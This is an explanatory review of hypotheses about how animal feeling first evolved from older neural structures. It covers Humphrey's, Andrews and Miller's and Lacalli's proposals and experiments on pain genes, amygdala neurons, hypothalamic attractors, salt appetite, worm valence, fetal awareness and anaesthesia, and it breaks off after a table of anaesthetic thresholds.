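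These boundaries are also hard to calculate in real systems. Theorists developed Φ on toy systems made of indivisible parts that are either on or off, and *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems* (2019) points out that most real systems are hard to describe that way. The theory also requires finding the highest value over every way of dividing a brain into parts and moments, which is intractable without some shortcut. The six-unit networks do have exact crossovers, but nobody has been able to calculate whether a worm's nervous system has one.

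## Which older structures might have been co-opted for feeling?

If feeling began with a small change, it was a change to something older, and researchers have proposed several candidates. Two of the proposals start from a problem that every moving animal faces. When a worm crawls, the ground rubs against its skin and sets off its touch receptors. Touch normally makes a worm pull back, so a worm that reacted this way to touch caused by its own movement could not crawl forward.

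### Discounting one's own movements

*Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) defines reafference as any effect an animal's own actions have on its senses. The rubbing a worm causes by crawling is reafference. A poke from a bird's beak is exafference, because its cause is outside the worm, but the same receptors respond to both.

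Many nervous systems use a copy of the motor command to distinguish sensory input caused by the animal's own movement from input caused by the outside world. The copy, called an efference copy or corollary discharge, goes to sensory parts of the nervous system as the command goes to the muscles. Those sensory parts use it to predict the input that the movement will cause and subtract it. If a fly turns right at 30 degrees per second, for example, the scene should slide left across its eyes at the same speed. If the scene slides at 35, the fly can attribute the extra 5 to something moving in the world.

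*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (Vallortigara, 2021) describes an experiment in which Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt turned a fly's head upside down and held it there with wax. The fly moved normally in the dark but kept circling in the light. With its head inverted, a right turn made the scene slide right, so the fly's prediction of how the scene would move doubled the mismatch instead of cancelling it. The fly's attempts to correct the error turned it further in the same direction.

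Jékely and colleagues give examples from several groups of animals. In the nematode *C. elegans*, certain neurons carry a record of the commands that move the head. While a fish swims, its nervous system damps the organ that senses water flow, and the damping can continue while the fish glides with its muscles at rest. The larva of one marine worm does without such a circuit. Some of its flow sensors sit at the spot on its head where the water stays still as it swims, so its own movement hardly affects them.

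### Humphrey's sequence

Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, gives the copied command a different use. He offers a history in which felt sensations grew out of bodily responses by small changes. (By "sentience" he means having sensations with a felt quality, whether or not they are pleasant or unpleasant.)

The history begins with an amoeba-like animal adrift in the sea. It wriggles in one way when salt touches its surface and in another when red light falls on it. Selection has matched each wriggle to whether the stimulus is good or bad for the animal. At first the responses are local. Later a central system issues them, but they are still reflexes and the animal feels nothing.

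As the animal's life becomes more complicated, it would benefit from a record of what is happening to it. In *The Privatization of Sensation* (2000), Humphrey argued that the animal need not analyse its sensory input afresh to get this record, because the command to wriggle already contains the location of the stimulus, its kind and what to do about it. The animal can therefore monitor a copy of its commands and infer the stimulus from its response. The crawling worm also uses a copy of its commands, but to predict a stimulus from a movement.

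Eventually the wriggle is no longer useful, though the record still is. The commands then stop driving muscles and go instead to the brain's map of the body, where signals from the sense organs arrive. Humphrey calls this privatisation, and he thinks the internal response kept the character of the old external one. He compares this to clocks, whose hands turn clockwise because the shadow on a northern sundial does, although nothing in a modern mechanism requires it.

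Privatisation creates a feedback loop because the commands now act on the map that triggers them. Activity can continue around the loop after the stimulus ends and settle into an attractor. According to Humphrey, the animal reads this attractor as a sensation with a felt quality. Small changes to the wiring could then dramatically alter the attractor, and with it the experience.

Humphrey says that such attractors have an "all-or-nothing character" and that the change might therefore have taken only a few hundred generations. He allows that species may differ in how much phenomenal consciousness they have, but he draws a categorical line between having some and having none. His number of generations is a guess based on the supposed abruptness of attractors, not on a genetic calculation. A single variant would need an advantage of roughly 10 per cent per copy to spread through a million animals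 in 300 generations.

The abruptness is open to doubt as well. Humphrey says that a delay differential equation would govern the loop, meaning that the rate at which activity changes depends on what the activity was slightly earlier. He does not specify one, but a simple example is

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* tanh(*x*(*t* − *T*))

Here *x* is activity, as before, *T* is the time a signal takes to go round the loop, and *k* is how strongly the returning signal pushes activity back towards rest. Because the signal arrives late, it can make activity overshoot the resting level. If *kT* is below π/2, or about 1.57, the overshoots shrink and activity returns to rest. Above that value, the overshoots persist and the loop oscillates with a period of 4*T*.

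Raising *kT* from 1.5 to 1.6 therefore creates a new attractor. But at 1.6 the activity swings only about 0.27 either side of rest, and the swings are smaller nearer the threshold. Some other delayed loops jump suddenly from rest to large swings, and Humphrey would have to show that the sensory loop is one of them.

### Could warmth have switched the loop on?

Humphrey suspects that only mammals and birds feel sensations, and that warm blood helped to produce these sensations about 200 million years ago. Nerve signals travel about 5 per cent faster for each extra degree Celsius. If these increases compound, warming a brain from 15 to 37 degrees makes its signals nearly three times as fast. In an excerpt from his book *Sentience*, Humphrey says "more than doubled", which is the result if the increases are added instead. He argues that faster signals shorten the loop and make recurrent activity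 more likely.

This would be a good example of an old structure working in a new context, because the wiring would not have to change. According to the equation, however, if signals travel nearly three times as fast and nothing else changes, *kT* falls from 1.6 to about 0.55 and the oscillation stops. If warmth also speeds up the cells' responses by the same factor, *k* rises as *T* falls, and the loop oscillates as before, only faster.

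A loop in which a pulse of excitation circulates has a similar problem. The pulse can keep going only if each cell has recovered by the time the pulse returns. Humphrey notes that warmth speeds up the signal but also shortens the recovery time by roughly the same percentage. If so, a pulse that returned too early in a cold brain would still return too early in a warm one.

Warming could create a new attractor if it affected some parts of the loop more than others. Humphrey points out that a high fever can set off an epileptic seizure, which shows that extra heat can cause runaway brain activity. But many lizards bask until their bodies are as warm as a mammal's, so heat alone would not separate the two groups. His better argument is that the attractors might not hold their shape from one day to the next in a brain whose temperature keeps changing. That would explain why sensations became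 reliable once they existed, but not how they began.

Some evidence supports the early parts of the sequence. Copies of motor commands exist in worms, insects and vertebrates, and loops between motor and sensory areas are common. But nobody has identified the attractor, and Humphrey says in his book that he is not ready to give a detailed model of the nerve cells involved. His case that complex behaviour can occur without felt sensation rests largely on blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they cannot see. He calls the whole sequence "something of a try-on" and expects it to be at best partly right.

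In Humphrey's account, feeling enters when the animal reads the attractor. He argues that a brain pattern can represent redness without being red, just as the printed text of *Moby Dick* is about a white whale though nothing in it is white or whale-like. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects to find redness among the neurons. But the analogy also depends on a reader, and at an earlier stage of Humphrey's history the animal already reads its own commands without feeling anything. A more elaborate pattern would give it more to read, but Humphrey assumes, without explaining why, that reading it would now feel like something.

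Vallortigara, who builds on Humphrey's idea, says that accounts based on reafference don't make clear how consciousness arises. He proposes that every stimulus triggers a small bodily response, and that a copy of this response turns detection into feeling unless a copy of some larger movement cancels it. When an object hits a resting finger, nothing cancels the copy, so the person feels the touch. When the person moves the finger onto the object, the copies cancel and the person mainly perceives an object. This matches some everyday experience, but pressing your thumb onto a drawing pin hurts even though you made the movement yourself.

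Vallortigara thinks feeling requires at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and one neuron between them. Very many animals would then qualify, including worms and insects, while Humphrey excludes even frogs and octopuses. Both think a copied command is an important old ingredient of feeling, so we cannot use that ingredient alone to determine which animals feel.

### A spare copy of the loop

Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, propose that feeling first helped animals to stay in groups. They argue that early animals lived close together and moved slowly and predictably, if at all. When muscles, better senses and flexible behaviour evolved around the start of the Cambrian, neighbours became hard to predict. Groups risked scattering just as predators were making it more useful to stay together. Animals that felt bad when alone and good in company would have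 watched their neighbours and adjusted to them.

Andrews and Miller offer an account of why feeling was useful but "remain silent" on how it first arose. They do suggest a physical basis for it. The neural loop that lets an animal discount sensations caused by its own movements may have been duplicated, perhaps in one of the genome duplications of the period. One loop could keep cancelling those sensations while the other fed sensory information back into the brain and supported awareness. The change would have been an exaptation that lasted because of its social benefits.

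Genes often evolve in this way, as the one for the spindle-orienting protein did. But a genome duplication copies only genes, so to get a second loop, the brain would also have to grow extra neurons and connect them suitably. Another problem is that the well-established genome duplications of roughly that age took place in the vertebrate line, after it had separated from the ancestors of insects and octopuses. Andrews and Miller think consciousness is widespread among animals, so most of the animals they have in mind would need a different duplication.

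The loop may also be younger than they suggest. They cite reafference in sponges and comb jellies as a sign of its early origin. Yet Jékely and colleagues, whose work they cite for this, distinguish reafference from the circuit that compensates for it, and regard that circuit as a later development. A sponge that senses the water current it creates has reafference, but it has no neurons and so no neural loop to duplicate.

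The link from the duplicated loop to feeling is the statement that awareness is "a function of feedback". But the original loop, which compared commands with sensations, already involved feedback, so it could have produced awareness without a duplicate if feedback is enough. If feedback isn't enough, the proposal needs an account of what the duplicate did differently. Andrews and Miller also leave open whether awareness, good and bad feelings (valence), or both together came first, and they offer the duplicated loop only as a possible source of awareness.

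Most of their evidence is about how much company matters to living animals. Rats prefer social contact to chocolate. In one experiment, trout accepted increasingly strong shocks to get near a companion, though goldfish did not. In mammals, the opioid system that regulates pain also affects social behaviour, and painkillers can reduce the distress of seeing someone else in pain. These findings make it plausible that social feelings are ancient, but we would expect much the same findings if ancient animals had sought company without feeling anything and social feelings had evolved later.

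Andrews and Miller propose two tests. If they are right, social cues should attract attention more strongly than other cues in a very wide range of species, including solitary ones, and animals in general should tend to treat moving objects as agents. They acknowledge that an experiment in which rhesus monkeys watched animated shapes found no such tendency. Positive results would support the social hypothesis but would provide little evidence for or against the duplicated loop.

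*The function(s) of consciousness revisited* (Lacalli, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that animals needed feeling to move together. A school of anchovies survives an attack only if it changes direction faster than the shark can. Assembling a conscious picture of the scene takes time, so early fish might have done better with quick unconscious filters. The argument concerns vision and does not rule out a slow, background unease in an animal that has lost its group.

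### Adding one module at a time

Lacalli's own proposal relies on small groups of neurons, which he calls modules, rather than a large loop. He suggests that each module produces one ingredient of experience. Over many generations, selection would set the number and strength of the modules, so the brain would not have to combine their outputs at the moment of experience. A simple consciousness could grow as modules were added. His main evidence is a set of small "hotspots" beneath the cortex that seem to generate the pleasure of liking something, as distinct from wanting it. These hotspots show that a small region can strongly affect a feeling, but not that it could produce one by itself.

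In *The function(s) of consciousness* (2024), Lacalli writes that one or a few lucky mutations might have been enough to make an unconscious pathway conscious, if conscious and unconscious processing are not very different. But he thinks it vanishingly unlikely that several distinguishable experiences arose this way, without selection over many generations.

Lacalli (2021), in *Consciousness as a Product of Evolution*, pictures the step using a map of every possible version of a circuit, on which neighbouring versions differ by the smallest possible change. The versions that produce a particular experience form an island. Near the shore, a tiny change can abolish the experience, turn it into another or create it where there was none, but a change of the same size further inland makes no difference. Selection should therefore favour inland circuits, because they pass the experience on more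 reliably.

If this picture is right, the first feeling animals probably had circuits very close to the shore, and some of their offspring may have felt nothing. Lacalli allows that the shore may be fuzzy, so the map alone does not imply that the onset of feeling was all-or-nothing. The map also does not explain why the islands exist. Lacalli treats their size and position as set by the nature of the world, and not as something selection can change.

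To explain how selection could act on an experience that had only just appeared, Lacalli (2023), in *Consciousness and its hard problems*, imagines an animal with two pathways from a sense organ to its muscles. They normally produce the same behaviour, but the second contains neurons that respond to the electric fields of other neurons. If the field slightly delays the animal's reaction to a smell, and the delay is useful, selection will strengthen the second pathway. If fields of the right kind are felt, an experience will come with that pathway.

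In this scenario, the old part is the electric fields that active neurons produce as a by-product, whether or not the fields have any use. Many researchers consider such fields too weak or too slow to matter for more than a few special purposes. Lacalli adds that selection favours the delay whatever the experience is like. The scenario also requires a brain already "on the cusp" of having experiences, and he concedes that the puzzle then becomes how the brain reached that point.

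Lacalli's latest work fits less well with the idea of co-option. He contrasts conversion, in which an existing pathway becomes conscious, with reallocation, in which a new conscious mechanism takes over part of an old one's job. He works mainly with reallocation and assumes that the modules had no unconscious predecessors. The skeleton offers an example of conversion in bone, which replaced cartilage but largely kept its pattern. It also offers one of reallocation, because the first internal skeletons took over from fluid-filled cavities that had supported the body in an entirely different way. If the modules arose by reallocation, as he assumes, they would be new structures made of old kinds of cells rather than exaptations in any strong sense.

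The steps could still be small. A first visual module might register only the total amount of light reaching both eyes. A second would let the animal distinguish left from right, and further modules would gradually build up a crude picture. The first module is the hardest to explain, because each later one adds to an experience that already exists.

Lacalli separates two questions about experience. The question of existence is how there can be any experience in a physical world. The question of realisation is how evolution built brains that have it, and only this question concerns natural selection. This separation lets biologists study how circuits change without first solving the mind–body problem. But Lacalli places the mechanism of awareness within realisation and says that it is unknown. Until it is known, nobody can tell whether making a module conscious would take one mutation or a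 thousand.

| | Humphrey | Andrews and Miller | Lacalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older part** | Bodily responses and copies of the commands for them | The loop that discounts an animal's own movements | An unconscious pathway or the electric fields of neurons; in later work, perhaps only the cell types |
| **What changes** | Commands turn inward and form a loop with attractors | The loop duplicates and the spare supports awareness | A pathway becomes conscious, or a new module appears |
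| **Size of the last step** | Small changes in wiring or brain temperature, over perhaps a few hundred generations | One duplication, plus new cells and connections | Possibly one or a few mutations |
| **Evidence** | Command copies and feedback loops exist; nobody has found the attractor | Animals value company, and social and pain systems overlap; nobody has found the spare loop | Small regions affect pleasure; nobody has shown that one feels anything alone |
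| **Where feeling is assumed** | The animal reads the attractor as a sensation | Feedback amounts to awareness | A module's activity comes with awareness |

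## Do small changes in living animals switch affect on, off or over?

Nobody can watch an unfeeling lineage begin to feel, but researchers can study what happens to affect when a gene, a group of cells or an animal's circumstances change. Most of this work is on people, rats and mice, which already feel. It can show that a small change removes or reverses a feeling, but not that one could create feeling where there was none, because the changed part may produce feeling only when the rest of the system is in place.

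### A missing channel and a weakened receptor

A ten-year-old boy in northern Pakistan performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He felt no pain, and he died in his early teens after jumping off a roof. Cox, Reimann and colleagues went on to study six children from three other families who had never felt pain anywhere in the body (*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, 2006). All had bitten their lips or tongues badly when small, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. When a doctor squeezed the Achilles tendon, pressed a thumbnail into a fingertip or drew blood, the children noticed but did not describe it as painful or unpleasant. Their sense of touch and their reflexes were normal. Nerve samples from two of them looked normal, even under an electron microscope.

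All six had inherited two broken copies of the gene SCN9A. It encodes Nav1.7, a sodium channel that is abundant in the neurons that detect damage and probably helps them fire. Each family had a different mutation. In two families, one letter of DNA had changed, and in the third, one was missing. When the team put the normal gene into cultured human cells, the current through the cell membrane was more than a hundred times the background level. With any of the three mutant genes, it was no greater than background. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2010) described a family with a smaller change, a single amino acid replaced in an otherwise complete protein. Family members with two copies of this mutation felt no pain.

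Few genetic changes are smaller than this, and the effect on a person's life is enormous. But the mutations probably block pain signals before they reach the brain. Cox and colleagues favoured that explanation, though they could not exclude a fault in the brain or spinal cord. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (2026) reports that losing the channel makes the sensory neurons less excitable and can also reduce how much transmitter they release in the spinal cord. In mice, this reduced release depends on the body's own opioids, and the opioid-blocking drug naloxone can restore sensitivity. If the same is true of people, those who have never felt pain still have much of the biology needed to feel it. Cox and colleagues also report nothing to suggest that the children lacked other bad feelings, such as fear or disappointment.

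Other mutations of the same gene make the channel open too easily. People with these mutations get attacks of severe burning pain in their hands and feet after mild warmth or moderate exercise. One altered protein can therefore make a harmless stimulus hurt, but only in someone who could already feel pain.

As it evolved, the naked mole-rat, an African rodent that lives underground, lost the increased sensitivity to heat pain that most mammals develop in inflamed skin. This sensitivity is why a warm shower hurts on sunburn. It develops when injured tissue releases nerve growth factor, which binds to a receptor called TrkA on sensory neurons. TrkA then strengthens the response of TRPV1, the channel through which neurons detect heat and capsaicin, the hot ingredient of chillies.

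To find out why, Omerbašić, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Hypofunctional TrkA Accounts for the Absence of Pain Sensitization*, moved receptors between species. Nerve growth factor more than doubled the response to capsaicin in mouse neurons but never increased it in naked mole-rat neurons. The mole-rat's TRPV1 behaved normally in mouse neurons, and mole-rat skin cells responded to nerve growth factor when they had a rat's TrkA. That left the mole-rat's own TrkA as the explanation. A hybrid receptor with the outer part of the rat's TrkA and the inner part of the mole-rat's performed about as poorly in frog eggs as the mole-rat's own.

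The inner part contains between one and three unusual amino acids, and Omerbašić and colleagues conclude that these are enough to disable the response. But they got that number by comparing species, and the hybrid they tested contained the mole-rat's whole inner part. Their experiment therefore does not show that any single replacement is sufficient, whereas Anderson and colleagues did show this for the spindle-orienting protein.

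The loss is also narrow. Naked mole-rats still pull away from heat and pinches, and inflammation still makes them more sensitive to pressure. *The naked truth* lists the claim that they feel no pain as a myth. Qiu and Smith (2025), in *Artemin sensitises mouse (Mus musculus) and naked mole-rat (Heterocephalus glaber) sensory neurons*, found that artemin, another inflammatory signal, still sensitises their neurons in a dish.

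The nearest example of switching a pain response on comes from the same species. Its slow pain fibres lack substance P, a signalling molecule that most mammals release in the spinal cord along with glutamate. *Extreme Physiology Extreme Tolerance to Hypoxia, Hypercapnia, and Pain* describes how Thomas Park and colleagues used a virus to deliver the gene for substance P to one foot. At first the animals withdrew either foot from a heat lamp after about 12 seconds. After the researchers put capsaicin on the skin, the animals withdrew the virus-treated foot much sooner, but the other foot as slowly as before.

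One added gene produced a response that the species lacks. But the mole-rat's ancestors probably had this response, so the experiment repaired an old pathway rather than creating a new one. The quicker withdrawal may also be just a faster reflex.

### Cells that make pain matter

Further inside the nervous system, detecting damage can be separated from the animal's apparent concern about it. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) studied the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Earlier work had linked damage to this region with a rare condition in which noxious stimuli can still be noticed and told apart but are no longer unpleasant.

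The team fitted nine mice with miniature microscopes and watched the neurons while applying painful heat, cold and pinpricks to a paw. About 24 per cent of the active neurons responded to at least one of these. About 6 per cent responded to painful stimuli but not to other things mice dislike, such as bitter tastes, loud noise and puffs of air in the face. The more strongly the group responded, the more vigorously the mouse tried to get away.

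Next, the team engineered mice in which the neurons active during pinpricks would make a receptor, so that a drug acting on it could silence those neurons and few others. On the drug, mice still detected a pinprick and jerked the paw back as often as before, but they attended to the paw less and tried to escape less often. The team also put mice on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Untreated mice soon learned to avoid both ends, while mice with silenced neurons kept returning to them and stayed longer. The drug did not make the mice less anxious in a maze or less fond of sugar water, so it had not simply dulled them.

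After the researchers damaged a nerve in the leg, the group's response to a light touch also roughly quadrupled, and the mice began trying to escape from the touch. Silencing the cells greatly reduced these escape attempts and made the injured mice almost indifferent to whether the floor was cold, but their reflexes remained as oversensitive as before.

Of all the experiments on genes and cells, this one bears most directly on the idea that nociception came first and unpleasantness later. A mouse with these neurons silenced behaves much as we would expect of an ancestor that detected damage and pulled away but wasn't bothered by it. But the mouse may still have been in pain and only less driven to act on it. Corder and colleagues propose that these neurons pass information about valence to other regions rather than produce the whole experience, and *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025)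 still gives them a similar role. The result shows that pain's unpleasantness depends on these cells in an otherwise intact brain, but not how much of the rest of the brain is also needed.

Silencing the right cells removed part of a pain response, whereas removing a single kind of signal only shortened an aggressive one. A male mouse stays aggressive for some time after meeting a rival, and activity in part of its hypothalamus also persists. This activity behaves like a line attractor, which means it can hold steady at any point along a continuous range of levels. The further along that range it is, the more aggressive the mouse. Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain* describes a test of whether the local cells generate this pattern or receive it from elsewhere. Researchers identified the cells involved, reactivated them with a laser and found that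 each pulse added to a persistent signal, as the attractor model predicts.

In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024), Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues then used gene editing to disable these neurons' receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, two signalling molecules that act more slowly than glutamate. The mice were already adults, so their brains had developed normally. Overall activity in the neurons fell only slightly, but it faded sooner after each stimulus, and the line attractor disappeared. The mice still fought, but less often and less vigorously.

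An anatomist would have had trouble telling these brains from normal ones, and so would anyone who measured only the average activity of the cells. This somewhat supports the idea that an important change in a brain could leave no obvious marker. The finding that losing two receptors can abolish an attractor is also mildly encouraging for Humphrey, who ties feeling to attractors. But the mouse's attractor represents a state that comes in degrees, while Humphrey has an all-or-nothing pattern in mind. And nobody has shown that the mouse feels angry. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, say only that such states "may contribute to emotional feelings in humans".

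In female mice, the same region has a line attractor that tracks readiness to mate. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that it appears and disappears with the oestrous cycle, which lasts about a week, while the average activity of the neurons stays about the same. The attractor can therefore vanish without any genetic change. Hormones seem to alter how the cells work together, so the same circuit can sustain a state on some days but not on others.

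### The same brain in a new state

Twelve rats in Michigan learned to avoid a metal lever. Each time it slid out of the wall, a tube squirted salt water about three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was paired with sugar water and a third with nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

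After at least 50 rounds of this, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats two injections that mimic a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced (*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, 2013). The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and still ignored the third.

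The rats could not have learned that salt was now pleasant, because they had not yet tasted it in their new state. When they did taste it later that day, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do for sugar. These reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. After the rats recovered their sodium, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

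Robinson and Berridge describe the reversal with a model in which the brain combines a remembered value with a factor for the body's present state. Leaving out a term for later events, the lever's current value is

*V* = *r* + ln *κ*

Here *r* is the value learned from experience and *κ* represents the body's state. If the body is as it was during training, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the learned value doesn't change. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. A *κ* of 7.4 brings its current value to zero, and a *κ* of 20 raises it to about +1. The logarithm has to be added because multiplying −2 by a positive number could never make it positive.

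In this model, the value changes gradually from negative through neutral to positive as *κ* grows. The rats' behaviour changed abruptly, but they had gone from normal sodium to a shortage overnight, and the researchers did not test them at levels in between. The experiment therefore shows that a change of bodily state can reverse an animal's response to a cue without any relearning, but it does not show whether the reversal has a threshold.

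It also does not work in every situation. In earlier experiments, newly deprived rats did not perform actions that would earn them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their own rats changed at once because a distinctive object signalled salt and could itself become attractive.

The mechanism is uncertain too. In separate rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after intense activity. The lever and the sodium shortage together raised Fos by as much as 1,700 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, while the shortage alone had a much smaller effect. Yet *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors there did not change the appetite for salt, although dopamine is thought to drive much of the region's influence on motivation.

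The nucleus accumbens can also help produce opposite behaviours depending on the animal's surroundings. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes an experiment in which Reynolds and Berridge (2008) injected the region with tiny amounts of a drug that blocks certain glutamate receptors. In an ordinary laboratory, injections towards the front of one part of the region made rats eat, and injections towards the back made them fearful. In a dark, quiet home cage, the sites that produced eating spread backwards until only a small strip at the far end still produced fear. Under bright lights and loud rock music, the fear sites spread forwards. The same dose at the same site in the same rat could therefore cause eating in one setting and fear in another.

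Only the context changed, since the drug and the tissue it acted on were the same both times. It is therefore risky to infer what an ancient brain structure did for an animal's feelings from its position alone. However, when the researchers used a drug that imitates the inhibitory transmitter GABA, the sites that produced eating and fear moved much less.

None of these measurements are of feeling. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts "wanting", "liking" and "fear" in quotation marks when he means observable processes that may occur without conscious experience. A rat that sticks out its tongue "likes" the salt in this sense, whether or not it enjoys the taste.

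The best reason to think that the feeling changes too comes from people. Food is more pleasant when we are hungry, and warmth is pleasant when we are cold but unpleasant when we are too hot. These changes can happen within an hour, and nobody thinks they require the brain to be rebuilt. If rats feel anything when they taste salt, their feelings probably change in a similar way.

### A worm that changes its mind about carbon dioxide

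The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but its preferences can reverse as completely as a rat's. Well-fed adults move away from carbon dioxide, while starved adults move towards it. Well-fed adults raised in air with a high concentration of the gas also move towards it.

Biologists have traced part of the reversal to individual cells. A pair of sensory neurons called BAG detects carbon dioxide and passes signals to a few other neurons. In worms raised in ordinary air, the gas inhibits one type of downstream neuron, AIY, and excites two others, RIA and RIG. In worms raised in high carbon dioxide, the gas excites AIY and inhibits RIA, and RIG does not respond. Starvation also silences RIG and changes how AIY responds. *The role of carbon dioxide in nematode behaviour and physiology* concludes that the worm uses a single pathway for both attraction and repulsion, and that the neurons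 in it respond differently after different experiences.

The two routes to attraction nevertheless differ at the molecular level. In *cGMP signaling regulates context-dependent sensory valence in C. elegans*, Frausto, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) found that worms raised in high carbon dioxide need an enzyme called EGL-4 to be attracted to the gas, but starved worms do not. The basis of attraction also differs in dauers, the tough larvae that the species forms when conditions are bad. In *Differential processing of a chemosensory cue across life stages*, Banerjee, Shih and colleagues (2023) traced it partly to a change in the connections between neurons. The starved adult is therefore close to a pure case of an old structure in a new context, but the dauer is not.

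Biologists who study the worm call this a change of valence, by which they mean only that it approaches what it used to avoid. No one knows whether carbon dioxide, or anything else, ever feels good or bad to the worm.

That uncertainty also limits what the rat experiments can show. If the worm feels nothing, then an animal's response to a stimulus can reverse with its bodily state without any feeling. The rats' sudden interest in the lever would then be evidence about affect only if we have other reasons to think rats feel, such as the similarity of their brains to ours.

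## Does feeling come on abruptly within a single life?

The rats that suddenly wanted salt could already feel things, if rats feel at all. But each rat grew from a fertilised egg, which presumably felt nothing, so feeling must have begun at some point in its life. Feeling also seems to stop when an animal goes under anaesthesia and return when it wakes. A particular experience begins whenever someone notices a word or a sound. Researchers can study all of these beginnings, and if they are abrupt, that might be a reason to expect that feeling began abruptly in evolution too.

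### Waking at birth

A fetus close to birth has most of the wiring that a newborn has. *The importance of 'awareness' for understanding fetal pain* (Mellor, Diesch and colleagues, 2005) nevertheless argues that it feels no pain, because it is never awake. On this account, chemicals in the womb keep it in a sleep-like state. These include adenosine, which also makes adults drowsy, and hormones from the placenta. At birth the baby loses the placenta and starts to breathe, its adenosine falls, and it wakes for the first time.

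If this is right, birth is a good example of existing circuits doing something new in a new context. A baby in an incubator at 30 weeks and one still in the womb at the same age would have similar brains, but only the baby in the incubator could feel anything.

Much of the evidence comes from sheep. According to O&G Magazine, sleep with or without rapid eye movements accounts for about 95 per cent of a fetus's brain activity near term, and Mellor and colleagues found no strong evidence that it is ever awake. The magazine infers that a fetus is not conscious and therefore feels no pain, but sleep alone doesn't show this. People who wake from rapid-eye-movement sleep usually report a dream, and some dreams are frightening, so a fetus that slept until birth might still feel something.

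*The fetal pain paradox* (2023) also disputes the claim that the fetus is sedated. It argues that the natural sedatives have an anaesthetic effect only when researchers inject them at high doses, and that a fetus can be aroused and responds to outside stimuli. The point about doses seems the stronger objection, since sleepers can respond to touch without waking.

Reissland (2026), in *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, describes an experiment in which pregnant women swallowed capsules of powdered kale or carrot. On ultrasound, fetuses exposed to kale made more crying faces than those exposed to carrot, but they made fewer at 36 weeks than at 32. Reissland takes the decline as a sign that the faces were not a reflex. But reflexes can also weaken with repetition, even in the sea snail *Aplysia*. The experiment suggests that a fetus registers flavours and perhaps remembers them, but it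 doesn't suggest that the fetus is awake. It now looks doubtful that a fetus is continuously sedated until birth, though birth may still make a baby much more wakeful.

### Dating the first experience

Other researchers date the onset by when connections form between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development* concludes from the anatomy that consciousness is unlikely before 24 weeks of gestation, while *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* dates the connections to around week 25. The system may not work as soon as the connections form, and Reissland notes that estimates of when it starts to work range from 25 weeks of gestation to about the first birthday. Some researchers think that the brainstem, which matures earlier, can support consciousness without the cortex.

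In *Consciousness in the cradle*, Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023) favour the view that consciousness begins early, at or near birth and perhaps in the last three months of pregnancy. Late-onset views instead tie consciousness to mental capacities that a child is unlikely to have before its first birthday. They cite evidence about brain networks, attention, how infants combine different senses, and responses to "global oddballs", which are stimuli that break a pattern set by earlier sequences.

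In the oddball test, a baby might repeatedly hear four identical tones followed by a different one. If the baby then hears five identical tones, no tone differs from the others, but the sequence breaks the pattern set by the earlier ones. Adults' brains respond to such a break with a late wave, usually only if they have noticed the pattern. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports similar responses in newborns and three-month-olds.

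At best, such a response shows that consciousness had begun by then. The baby may have been conscious for weeks before it could follow the pattern. Noticing a pattern of tones also doesn't show that anything feels good or bad to the baby.

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, surveyed 247 people at two conferences, about a fifth of those registered. Three-quarters thought that newborns are conscious, and 87 per cent thought that newborns have affective experience. Asked when consciousness begins, 44 per cent chose the period from about 24 weeks of gestation until birth, 13 per cent chose an earlier stage of pregnancy, only 10 per cent chose birth itself, and 19 per cent chose some time after birth. The survey had no question about how abruptly consciousness begins.

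Reissland holds that feeling develops along a continuum, and proposes asking which elements of consciousness are present at each stage. The evidence includes a study of fetuses between 24 and 36 weeks. The proportion of anticipatory movements, in which a fetus opened its mouth before its hand arrived, rose by about 8 per cent with each week of age. This is good evidence that control of movement develops gradually. But the proportion could still rise smoothly even if a fetus began to feel within a single second in week 27.

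### Going under and coming back

Anaesthesia is easier to study because researchers can turn the dose up and down. Friedman, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, exposed mice and fruit flies to rising and then falling concentrations of anaesthetic gas. They counted a mouse as anaesthetised when it could no longer turn over from its back, and a fly when it stopped moving for at least five minutes. The animals stopped responding at higher concentrations than those at which they began responding again. The table gives the anaesthetic concentration at the midpoint of each transition for a group of animals, as a percentage of the gas they breathed.

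| Animals and anaesthetic | Responses stop | Responses return |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, halothane | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Mice, isoflurane | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Flies, halothane | 0.52 | 0.22 |
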